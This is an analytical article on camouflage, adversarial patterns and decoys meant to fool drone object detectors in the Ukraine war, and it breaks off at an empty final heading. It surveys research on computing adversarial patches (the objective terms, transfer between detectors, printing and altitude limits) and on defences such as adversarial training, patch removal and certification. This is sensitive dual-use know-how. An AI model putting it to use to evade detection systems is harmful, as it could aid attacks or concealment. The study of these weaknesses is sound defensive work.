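No public measurement shows whether the stripes worked. Videos of burning striped trucks leave out the striped trucks that got through. The open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg, but a comparison also requires knowing what share of all trucks on the road had stripes. Suppose 13 of 130 destroyed trucks had stripes. If striped trucks made up 10% of the traffic, the paint made no visible difference. If they made up 20%, striped trucks were hit at less than half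 the rate of plain ones, though perhaps because they used safer roads. Nobody has published a direct test, which would run the detector on footage of the same trucks before and after painting.

The stripes could also backfire. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But many of these strikes happen on roads that civilians also use. Marijan warned that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The drone would then miss fewer striped trucks but raise more false alarms, some of which could lead to attacks on civilians.

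### Tyres on bombers and stripes on drones

From about August 2023, satellite images showed parked Russian air force bombers and strike aircraft under old tyres. A picture taken on 28 August shows the tyres on the wings and central fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 Air Base. *The War Zone* suggested at the time that Russia was using the tyres to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with stored images of the target.

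In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI models and data that when an aircraft has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore's remark describes an effect on models and doesn't establish Russia's purpose, though Newdick treats it as confirmation. It is better evidence than any available for the stripes, because Moore's job gave access to military systems and test results, but Moore did not say which models had difficulty or how often they failed. The tyres could also confuse a trained detector without stopping any missile, because a weapon that matches stored images works differently. It looks for the position where its view best matches the stored image, and a good match on the rest of the aircraft might be enough.

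Tyres laid on an aircraft's wings leave most of its outline visible from above. If a detector still fails to recognise the aircraft, it probably relies heavily on the surface of the wings as well as their shape, much as a detector can rely on the ground around a vehicle.

Some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to make it harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify them, according to the *Economist* article in Infobae. The evidence is thin, because the article does not name the drones or report any effect on interceptors. The paint would probably matter most when an interceptor views its target from above. Seen from below against a bright sky, a drone is often little more than a dark silhouette, and stripes on it are hard to make out.

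### A measurement on nets, branches and covers

There is better evidence for more traditional camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), from TNO and Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested a detector on photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. The detector already had general training, and they trained it further on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the PzH 2000 howitzer.

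They then collected 303 test photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web, of which 93 showed foliage, 141 netting and 69 multispectral covers. They could find camouflaged examples for only seven of the 15 classes, and multispectral covers on only four. For comparison, they used 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles from the same seven classes.

The detector's mAP fell from 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered it most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4. Multispectral covers lowered it only to 75.4.

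Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape. Foliage and nets break up a vehicle's silhouette and edges, while a multispectral cover changes the surface but leaves most of the contours visible. The choice of vehicles may also have contributed. Six of the seven classes have tracks, a turret and a barrel, which makes them easy to confuse. The seventh, the Fennek, is a wheeled reconnaissance vehicle, and it is one of four classes in the multispectral test but one of seven in the other two.

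Painted stripes and multispectral covers are only loosely comparable. Both leave a vehicle's shape intact, which might suggest that stripes do only modest damage to recognition, but stripes also add strong edges that a cover lacks.

### Camouflage from an image editor

The same researchers then tried to repair the detector without showing it any photographs of real camouflage. They used a generative AI model to make three edited versions of each of the 360 training photographs, one with foliage, one with netting and one with a multispectral cover, for a total of 1,080 images. Their written instructions were to add the camouflage and leave the vehicle and scene unchanged.

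Labelling the new images took little work. Each image kept the class label of its original photograph, and software drew a new bounding box, which people checked by eye. The editing model sometimes enlarged or removed a gun barrel. The researchers judged about 10% of the images faulty, but excluding them did not meaningfully change the results.

The researchers compared two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, with a much cruder method that laid black bars over 20% to 40% of each photograph. The table gives the average mAP over three training runs. In every row except the last, a quarter of the detector's training images were altered and the rest were originals, which they repeated to reach that ratio.

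| Added to the real photographs | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux images | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen images | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Images from an adapted Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, as half of the images | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

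The researchers calculated the "all camouflage" score on the pooled photographs, not by averaging the three columns to its right, so it can be lower than all three.

With Qwen's images, the score rose by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting. Across all camouflage it rose by 13.1 points, which closed 44% of the gap between camouflaged and uncamouflaged vehicles. The detector did not get worse at recognising vehicles without camouflage.

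Some of the gain came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles, since even black bars, which look nothing like a net, raised the overall score by 5.8 points. Realism seems to account for much of the rest, especially on foliage, where Qwen's images led to a score 15.6 points higher than the bars did. Adding bars to Qwen's images did not improve the score further.

With multispectral covers, however, training on Qwen's images lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because Qwen had seen few such covers in its own training and drew them badly. The researchers therefore adapted Qwen with only 14 pairs of pictures, each pairing a real photograph of a covered vehicle with a version from which Qwen had removed the cover. When the adapted model's images made up half of the training set, the score reached 79.8, 4.4 points above the original detector's.

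That gain is much less certain than the other two. When black bars also made up half of the images, they reached 77.3 on multispectral covers, and their results varied so much between runs that the 2.5-point difference may be due to chance. The mix that was best for multispectral covers was also worse for foliage and netting, so a developer who expects all three has to compromise.

More edited images did not necessarily improve results. A detector trained only on Flux's images scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones. It had apparently learned to rely on traces of the editing, which fails on real photographs. A detector trained only on Qwen's images scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly below the detector that had never trained on camouflage.

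Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. These results suggest that some of those images need not be photographs. An image-editing model could probably add zebra stripes to a picture of a truck more easily than it could draw a multispectral cover, since stripes are easy to describe and common in ordinary pictures. But the person prompting the model has to know what the new camouflage looks like, and Stein and colleagues did not test stripes.

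### The view from above

Nearly all the test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles were generally easy to find even under camouflage, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A drone searching a road from several hundred metres has to find the vehicle first.

A drone's detector could therefore lose less or more than the drop of about 30 points measured in this test. A detector loses points in the test for confusing a Leopard 2 with an American M1A2 tank, but a drone whose only class is "tank" could not make that mistake. On the other hand, a net that leaves the wheels and lower hull visible from the side may cover everything a camera overhead could see. If the vehicle is also only 15 pixels long, the detector may miss it entirely.

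The gains might not carry over either. Realistic leaves and netting helped the detector in close-up, but at 15 pixels most of that detail disappears, and matching the colour and brightness of the ground may matter more. An editing model would also have to add camouflage convincingly to very small vehicles seen from above. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector, and they identified their best training mixes by scores on the test photographs, which tends to overstate the gains.

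A better test for drones would film the same vehicles with and without nets from several heights and count how many the detector missed. Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, note a lack of research on camouflage in real terrain against a wide range of modern sensors. In their pilot study, 23 Czech military students looked for objects including a mortar under natural vegetation and a vehicle under a net, at distances of roughly 150 to 400 metres. Their tools included binoculars, a thermal scope and a small drone, but the drone had no automatic recognition, so the experiment tested the camouflage only against people.

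## Patterns computed to defeat a detector

An adversarial pattern is camouflage that engineers compute to defeat a particular detector. They run the detector on pictures of the target while software changes the pattern in small steps, each in the direction that most lowers the detector's confidence score. They can print the result as a patch for a roof or spread it over a whole vehicle or uniform. Some of these patterns look like coloured noise, and others much like ordinary camouflage. Nothing published about Russia's striped trucks suggests that anyone computed the stripes this way.

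### What the software minimises

Developers train a detector by adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. To compute a pattern that defeats it, an attacker keeps those parameters fixed and changes the pattern to increase the error. Because a detector is a long chain of simple calculations, software can work backward from its score to calculate how making a dot in the pattern slightly redder or darker would change that score.

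Published methods differ in detail, but most minimise a sum like the one used for patches on cars by Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*:

(highest score on the target, averaged over many views) + a × (unprintable colour) + b × (roughness)

The first term makes the detector miss the target. A detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one truck, with scores of perhaps 0.83, 0.61 and 0.34. If only the first score fell below a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still report the truck because of the second, so the software always lowers whichever score is currently highest.

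The software pastes the pattern into many pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels and averages over them, because a pattern tuned to one photograph may stop working as soon as the drone turns. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pattern with a good average can still work poorly in some views. Its method gives extra weight to the angles and lighting in which the pattern works worst.

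The other two terms keep the pattern physically possible. One penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the other penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring dots, which printing and distance tend to blur. The numbers a and b set how much each penalty counts. Smoothing can help even before printing. In one of Woo and Lee's digital tests, a pattern computed without the roughness penalty lowered the detector's score by 33%, and one with a moderate penalty lowered it by about 80%. With a very heavy penalty, the pattern became almost a single colour and the reduction was 47%.

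A patch is much less effective when it has to work in every view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference in simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When each image had its own patch, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. With a single patch for all vehicles and views, it lost only 6.5%, and only 3% if the patch also had to be printable. The comparison used just 24 images, but the gap is wide. A truck can't be repainted for every frame, so if a patch was computed for one image, hiding the vehicle in that image is weak evidence that it would work in practice.

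### Known and unknown detectors

Researchers usually study white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, to show the worst case. To do this in war, an army would first have to obtain the enemy's detector, perhaps from a drone that came down intact. This is plausible, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code on a Russian drone's unencrypted computer. But the enemy's next software update might contain a different model.

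An attacker who doesn't have the real detector can compute the pattern against a substitute and hope it also works on the real one. Researchers call this transfer, and it is possible because detectors trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar cues. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, consider this the most practical attack because pre-trained models are often publicly available. If the drone's developers started from the same public model, the substitute may closely resemble the real detector.

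Patterns vary greatly in how well they transfer to detectors they weren't computed against. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns against two detectors and tested the patterns digitally on eight. The table shows how often each detector missed the person.

| Detector tested | Pattern computed against Faster R-CNN | Pattern computed against YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
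| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

The pattern computed against YOLOv8 worked on 67% of the images with that detector but on only 14% with YOLOv9, which is in the same family. The pattern computed against Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv8 almost as often as the YOLOv8 pattern did. An attacker who knows only a detector's family therefore can't predict with much confidence how well a pattern will work.

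Large models seem harder to fool. Lou and colleagues computed a pattern to cover a whole car and hide it from YOLOv3, then tested it in a driving simulator. Average precision, the single-class version of mAP, fell from 53 to 2 on YOLOv3. It fell from 90 to 74 on DINO and from 94 to 67 on GLIP, both much larger models. Models of that size suit a server better than a small drone, so the same pattern could hide a truck from the drone's own software but not from a larger model flagging targets on a server.

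### From the screen to the sky

A pattern that works on a screen must still work after it is printed and photographed. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the ones they had requested. Limiting the software to colours that the printer could produce made the patch more effective against some models and less effective against others.

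The camera imposes a stricter limit. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a panel two metres wide spans about 36 pixels (2 ÷ 0.056). The pattern that Shrestha and colleagues computed had 256 dots along each side, so each pixel in the drone's image blended about 50 dots into one colour. The researchers blurred the pattern during the computation so that it would not rely on detail the camera would lose.

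If the same camera flies twice as high, the panel spans only 18 pixels. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the patch defeated one segmentation model in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres but in less than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Over all heights, it succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and in none when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A zoom lens would put more pixels on the panel and could restore some of the effect at greater heights.

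*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect at ground level with printed patches meant to hide people. The detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres, so the patches became much less effective at a distance far shorter than a drone's usual height.

### Two tests with printed patches

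Woo and Lee and Shrestha and colleagues both tested printed patches on vehicles seen from above, and got very different results.

| | Woo and Lee | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three full-size cars | Two die-cast models |
| Camera | On a building about 40 m up, and on a drone at about 60 m | Close to the models, at distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3, known to the attacker | RetinaNet, known to the attacker |
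| Material | 7,351 video frames | 21 pairs of photographs |
| Measure | Average score with the patch, divided by average score without it | Share of detections lost |
| Result for patches on the vehicle | 0.20 to 0.34 from the building, 0.21 to 0.75 from the drone | None lost, upper bound 0.133 |

Woo and Lee's roof patches were sheets of coated paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.25 lowers its average score to about 0.23, well below a detection threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.75, the weakest result from the drone, would lower it only to about 0.68, so the detector would usually still report the car. The paper's averages do not show how often the detector missed a car in individual frames. The table of outdoor results also cites a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, so the footage may come from that experiment.

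The patch that worked best in simulation, a set of strips laid on the ground around the car, did worse outdoors. In digital images it lowered the score by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the strips gave ratios of 0.43 and 0.75. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, so small errors or a change of viewpoint weaken them. A roof patch, unlike the strips, stays in position when the car moves.

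Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on model vehicles and photographed each model from the same position with and without the decal. The models could stand in for full-size vehicles seen from the air because a small object close to the camera looks the same size as a large one farther away. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photos of all 21 pairs.

The test was too small to show whether the decal's effect had survived printing. If the decal succeeded with probability p each time, the chance of no successes in 21 independent attempts would be (1 − p)²¹. This falls to 5% when p is 0.133, so the researchers could rule out higher success rates with 95% confidence. But their simulations had given a rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, which the test could not rule out.

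Even the bound of 0.133 may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are not fully independent. With seven independent attempts, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.35. The decal succeeded once at a simulated height below the researchers' chosen range, lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues say their bound should not be applied to full-size vehicles outdoors.

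The different measures do not fully explain why the two tests disagree. A patch can lower a score a lot without pushing it below the threshold, but the decals lowered RetinaNet's score by only 0.024 on average, and nearly all of that drop came from one camera position. Woo and Lee's patches often removed most of the score.

The patterns and the detectors also differed. Shrestha and colleagues required their decal to resemble an ordinary cargo marking and to work against two models at once, which left the software far fewer patterns to choose from. In a separate simulation with a smaller patch, their realism requirements cut the success rate against one segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%. YOLOv3 may also be easier to fool than RetinaNet. Neither experiment changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

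The teams also differed in how they separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. Any large object on a roof hides part of the vehicle and makes it look less familiar. A control patch of the same size, without a computed pattern, shows how much covering the roof contributes. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that four detectors lost between 3% and 7% of vehicles with the computed patch and between 1% and 5% with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to any detector's losses.

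Woo and Lee also used a control patch, but only in digital images. A random patch on the roof lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 20, and the computed patch lowered it to 6, so the random patch alone caused 36 of the 50 points lost. The computed pattern made more difference to the average score, which fell by 29% with the random patch and 73% with the computed one.

If a random patch had worked equally well outdoors, it would have produced a ratio of about 0.71. The ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 from the building are much lower, so the computed pattern probably contributed there. The ratio of 0.75 from the drone could have come from covering the roof with any printed sheet.

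### Patterns over a whole surface

Covering a whole vehicle or uniform gives the attacker more area and makes the pattern visible from more sides. Several 2026 designs limit the colours so that the pattern looks more like normal camouflage.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns made from fixed sets of colours. The software can only move 256 points around, and each point colours the area nearest to it. The patterns resemble the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies use. The researchers put them on the clothes of computer-generated people and compared each one with random arrangements of the same colours and number of points, so the arrangement must account for any difference in detection. In the best case, the detector's average precision was 70 with the random arrangements and 26 with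 the computed one.

The patterns, computed against one version of the YOLOv10 detector, also worked on other YOLO models. The average drop ranged from 18 points on the most resistant model to 51 on the least resistant. Nearly all of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the arrangement but switched to another set of colours. An army therefore couldn't simply recolour a woodland pattern for the desert, and mud or fading might also weaken the effect. The researchers left physical tests for later work.

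Yan and colleagues computed a clothing pattern with a method that favours military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. They printed the pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that the pattern remained effective against five detectors as the person's pose, distance and angle to the camera changed. However, they give the success rates only in a chart and describe no comparison with ordinary clothes. They computed the pattern using a simulated camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it may not work as well from directly overhead.

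Physical tests on vehicles have been smaller. Lou and colleagues covered a 1:24 scale model car with printed stickers and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91 to 28. With five patterns from earlier methods, it fell to between 33 and 83. These patterns serve as a rough control, because at least one full covering of stickers had little effect, so the stickers alone can't explain the best pattern's success.

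*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor trained to repaint cars in aerial photographs so that they match their surroundings and also fool a detector. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used photographs of New Zealand in which each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres. Average precision fell from about 98 to between 11 and 28 on the detectors used to train the editor. On other detectors, it fell to between 11 and 39.

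Part of this drop probably comes from ordinary camouflage, since a car painted like the ground around it is hard for any model to detect. Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, recognised that a vehicle was present in 96% of the original images but only about 11% of the edited ones. The editor also made a separate version for each photograph, which the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues suggests is much easier than finding one paint scheme that works in every view.

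In a physical test, Fang and colleagues projected edited images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence dropped noticeably. But paint has to work from every direction, while a projected image only has to work from one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape or materials. Neither they nor Lou and colleagues tested a pattern on a full-size vehicle.

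### Training against the patterns

The most direct defence is adversarial training. Developers compute patterns that fool their own detector, add them to training images with the correct labels, and train the detector to find the targets despite the patterns. In the strictest version, they compute a new pattern at every training step, because an old one stops working as the detector improves. *IPG* (2025) notes that this is impractical for object detectors, since a patch can appear in so many places in an image.

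Adversarial training can also make a detector worse at recognising ordinary targets. Wang and colleagues cite one method for object detectors that lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 36% on images without patches. They therefore propose a less demanding substitute called ARMOR, which they tested on cars filmed by a fixed overhead camera, using fewer than 1,000 training images.

ARMOR puts patches of random dots on the cars during training, so that the detector learns not to depend on any one part of the roof. It also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes to stop the detector from relying on the background. The detector could then learn that anything that isn't black is a car, so a final stage of training mixes in unaltered images.

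On cars with adversarial patches, ARMOR raised the score by as much as 0.32 compared with other recent defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. Cars without patches still scored above 0.90. The evaluation also included patterns computed with full knowledge of the defended detector, which is a much harder test than reusing old ones. The 0.32 gain is a best case, however, and a higher score prevents a missed detection only if it lifts the car above the threshold.

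### Removing the patch

Another defence is to find the patch in the image and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such methods on 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. The images showed people, mostly from ground level. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector but did not design the patches to get past the defences.

Without a defence, average precision was 31. The three best methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, but their worst results were 56, 41 and 47 respectively. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video, while NutNet was among the fastest.

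Removing patches can make detection worse when the detector already resists them fairly well. The YOLOv7 detector scored 65 on patched images with no defence, 64 with NutNet and 57 with DIFFender. A defence that mistakes part of a real target for a patch may erase detail the detector needs.

Newer defences try to repair the image instead of just covering the suspicious area. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a generative model to redraw the whole image, then replaces only the areas it identifies as adversarial. But an attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the computation and search for a pattern that defeats both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, although those with complex or random elements held up better.

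Some removal methods look for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, but a pattern designed for a distant aerial camera has to consist of large, smooth areas. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that this could make their decals harder to find, though they did not test any defence. A pattern that covers a whole truck is even harder to deal with, because removing all of it would also remove the truck.

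### What a patch certificate assumes

Certified defences are meant to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) presents one for models that list the kinds of object in a picture, and describes its certificate as a lower limit on performance. The limit holds for any pattern the attacker prints on the patch, including ones not yet invented, as long as the patch stays within an agreed set of positions and sizes.

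Many certified defences cover part of the image with a mask, run the model, and repeat this with the mask in other positions. If the mask is at least as large as the patch and the positions cover every place the patch could be, at least one masked image contains no part of the patch. By combining the results, the defence can prove for some images that no patch within the limits could change the answer.

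The size limit matters. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences for models that classify whole images, and reports that one method's certified accuracy fell significantly as the patch grew. It also reports that one defence succeeded against more than 80% of actual patch attacks, but that rate was measured against particular attacks and does not provide a certificate's guarantee.

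The number of patches matters too. ObjectSeeker is a certified defence for object detectors that does not need to know a patch's shape, size or position in advance. But *DisPatch* notes that it handles only one patch per image, and Wang and colleagues add that large patches also defeat it. A convoy with a patch on each truck's roof would break the one-patch assumption whenever two trucks appeared in the same frame.

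Randomised smoothing, another certified approach, combines the model's answers on many noisy copies of each image. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical for object detection because it requires thousands of runs per frame. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 copies per frame would mean 30,000 runs a second. Its certificate also covers only changes whose total size across the whole image stays below a set limit, which a bold patch can easily exceed.

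For drones, the hardest limit for a patch certificate to satisfy is the size of the patch relative to the target. A two-metre square panel covers 20% of a truck that measures 8 by 2.5 metres from above, even when the panel spans only 36 pixels in each direction and fills less than 0.1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. A mask that is sure to hide the panel must hide at least that much of the truck. If the pattern covers the whole truck, a mask large enough to hide the pattern leaves no truck for the detector to find. Current patch certificates therefore offer little protection against a fully painted vehicle.

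## Decoys and false targets

A good decoy looks just like the real vehicles in a detector's training images, whereas camouflage makes a real vehicle look less like them. If a detector draws a box around an inflatable tank and labels it "tank" with a score of 0.85, that counts as a false alarm, even though the detector is doing what its developers trained it to do. They labelled the training images by what was visible, and an inflatable tank has a visible hull, turret and barrel.

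Developers can train a detector to recognize striped trucks by adding pictures of them to the training images and labeling them as trucks. To teach it to reject decoys, however, they need a visible difference between the decoy and the real vehicle, and the decoy's builder tries to eliminate any such difference. Software that rejects unfamiliar objects helps little, because a good decoy looks like the vehicles in the training images.

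A decoy's builder only has to hide differences that a drone's camera could record. If a replica fighter jet has a one-metre air intake of the wrong shape, a careful analyst might notice it when a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground, because the intake is then about 10 pixels wide. When the frame covers a kilometre, the intake is only about two pixels wide, too few to show its shape.

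### Decoys in use in 2026

Both sides use inflatable decoys. In November 2026, El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* reported on a *Daily Telegraph* investigation that found Chinese replicas of jets, tanks and air defence systems for sale on Chinese and Russian trading sites. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. Manufacturers, including Gauss, advertise models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and shelters that give off heat as if they held equipment.

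Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia* reports on a Gauss advertisement in which a saleswoman describes an order for 500 inflatable tanks. She says the customer then asked for heating pads and metallic paint, which would make sense if the aim was to fool thermal cameras and radar. This is a seller's account, and the scale of the trade is unclear. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* cites Russian imports of at least $121.8 million under the customs category that includes inflatable decoys. The category also covers camping and sports equipment, so the figure does not show how much Russia spent on decoys.

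The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to Ukraine's army, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026). Ukraine also uses inflatable decoys by Viktor Talanov, a former designer of hot-air balloons and bouncy castles. Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* cites a report by the British military broadcaster BFBS Forces News that many decoys contain heat sources. The broadcaster also described mock Starlink terminals, which draw fire away from real communications equipment.

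Painted outlines are probably the cheapest decoys. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported fighter jets painted on the concrete at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea and at least 12 more Russian airbases, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, the airpower specialist Justin Bronk suggested that the paintings were probably meant to draw attack drones whose simple cameras recognise aircraft shapes.

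The newest decoys imitate people. On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces were setting up dummy positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns. The decoys resemble the mobile teams Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN considers them a likely response to drones with machine vision, such as the Hornet-2, but notes that there is no reliable data on whether they work. Human pilots might also steer a drone away from what looks like a gun crew.

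### How decoys lower precision

Suppose a detector reports 70% of real vehicles and 60% of decoys, and raises no other false alarms. If it observes 100 vehicles and 100 decoys a day, it reports 70 vehicles and 60 decoys, a precision of 54%. If the number of decoys rises to 300, it reports 180 of them, and precision falls to 28%. The detector still finds 70 vehicles, but an analyst who spends two minutes on each report spends six hours a day looking at decoys.

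Developers then retrain the detector, and it reports only 10% of decoys.

| Decoys reported | Precision with one decoy per vehicle | Precision with three decoys per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% |
| 10%, after retraining | 88% | 70% |

The other side would need 18 decoys for every real vehicle, instead of three, to push the detector's precision back down to 28%. It would probably do better to build a new kind of decoy that the detector has not yet been trained to reject.

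The example assumes that the retrained detector still finds 70% of real vehicles. It may find fewer if the cues it uses to reject decoys also appear on some real vehicles. A crew could exploit this by making a real tank look fake, for example by adding imitation inflatable seams.

The 60% is invented because armies do not publish how often their detectors report decoys. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (War on the Rocks, October 2026), Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain that detects and classifies objects and decides what to attack. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

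Maurin expects a new decoy to work only briefly, until the other side has confirmed examples to train on. Even a decoy that the software rejects may first use up some computing capacity or an analyst's attention. Maurin describes both effects as hypotheses, because outsiders cannot see what the classifiers decide. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and has a commercial reason to claim more, which makes this caution more credible.

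### The cost of a false target

Decoys are most cost-effective when the enemy has to use an expensive weapon against them. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones along with armed Shahed drones. The Gerbera is made mostly of foam and the Parodiya of wood. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar strongly, so it looks about as large on radar as a Shahed. Maurin puts the price of each decoy below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

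Defenders cannot ignore decoys that they cannot tell apart from armed drones. In the Associated Press's *Operation False Target*, from November 2024, a Ukrainian air force spokesman described each drone as just a point on the radar, with a speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian gunner said that crews learned which kind they had hit only after shooting it down. According to a person familiar with the production, a Russian factory was then building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000, enough to build at least five decoys.

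Cheap interceptors have changed this calculation. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so the defender spends less than the attacker if it brings down a $10,000 decoy with fewer than four Stings. But the defender still needs enough Stings and crews on the night of an attack.

The mix of drones has changed too. Decoys must have made up well under half of the drones Russia launched in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, compared with half in media reports that Maurin cites. That week, 1,126 of more than 1,900 drones were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and the remaining 40% or so included conventional Shaheds as well as any decoys. A defender who measures speed should be able to tell the much faster jet-powered drones from slow decoys, but speed is less useful for picking out a conventional Shahed.

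Recognising a decoy's shape may no longer be enough to dismiss it. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has described an armed version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. An interceptor's detector trained to skip Gerberas might let the armed version through.

Ground decoys can cost far more than the drones that attack them. Maurin puts high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000. That was a reasonable price when the enemy might fire a Javelin anti-tank missile, for which the US Department of Defense paid $216,717 in 2021. But mass production has cut the cost of a small attack drone to about $400, excluding its explosive and any special sensor. A $10,000 decoy would have to use up 25 of these drones to cover its own cost.

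Decoys can cost more and still be worthwhile against drones with more advanced software. A $10,000 decoy recovers its cost after absorbing two $6,000 Hornets. If the Chinese replicas cost a few hundred dollars each, a single Hornet strike would more than cover the cost of one, but that price may not include a heater or radio transmitter. Maurin thinks a decoy meant to use up small attack drones should cost only a fraction of $400, and found no documented use of a heat or radio emitter that cheap.

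Comparing prices also leaves out the vehicles that decoys save. Suppose an attacker has 50 drones for the day, each drone destroys whatever it attacks, and 28% of reported targets are real. The attacker destroys 14 trucks and 36 decoys. Without decoys, it would have destroyed 50 trucks. If each decoy costs $1,000, the defender loses $36,000 worth of decoys to drones worth $14,400, but keeps 36 trucks. This advantage shrinks as the attacker gets more drones, because it can then hit everything the detector reports.

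### Decoys that fool people

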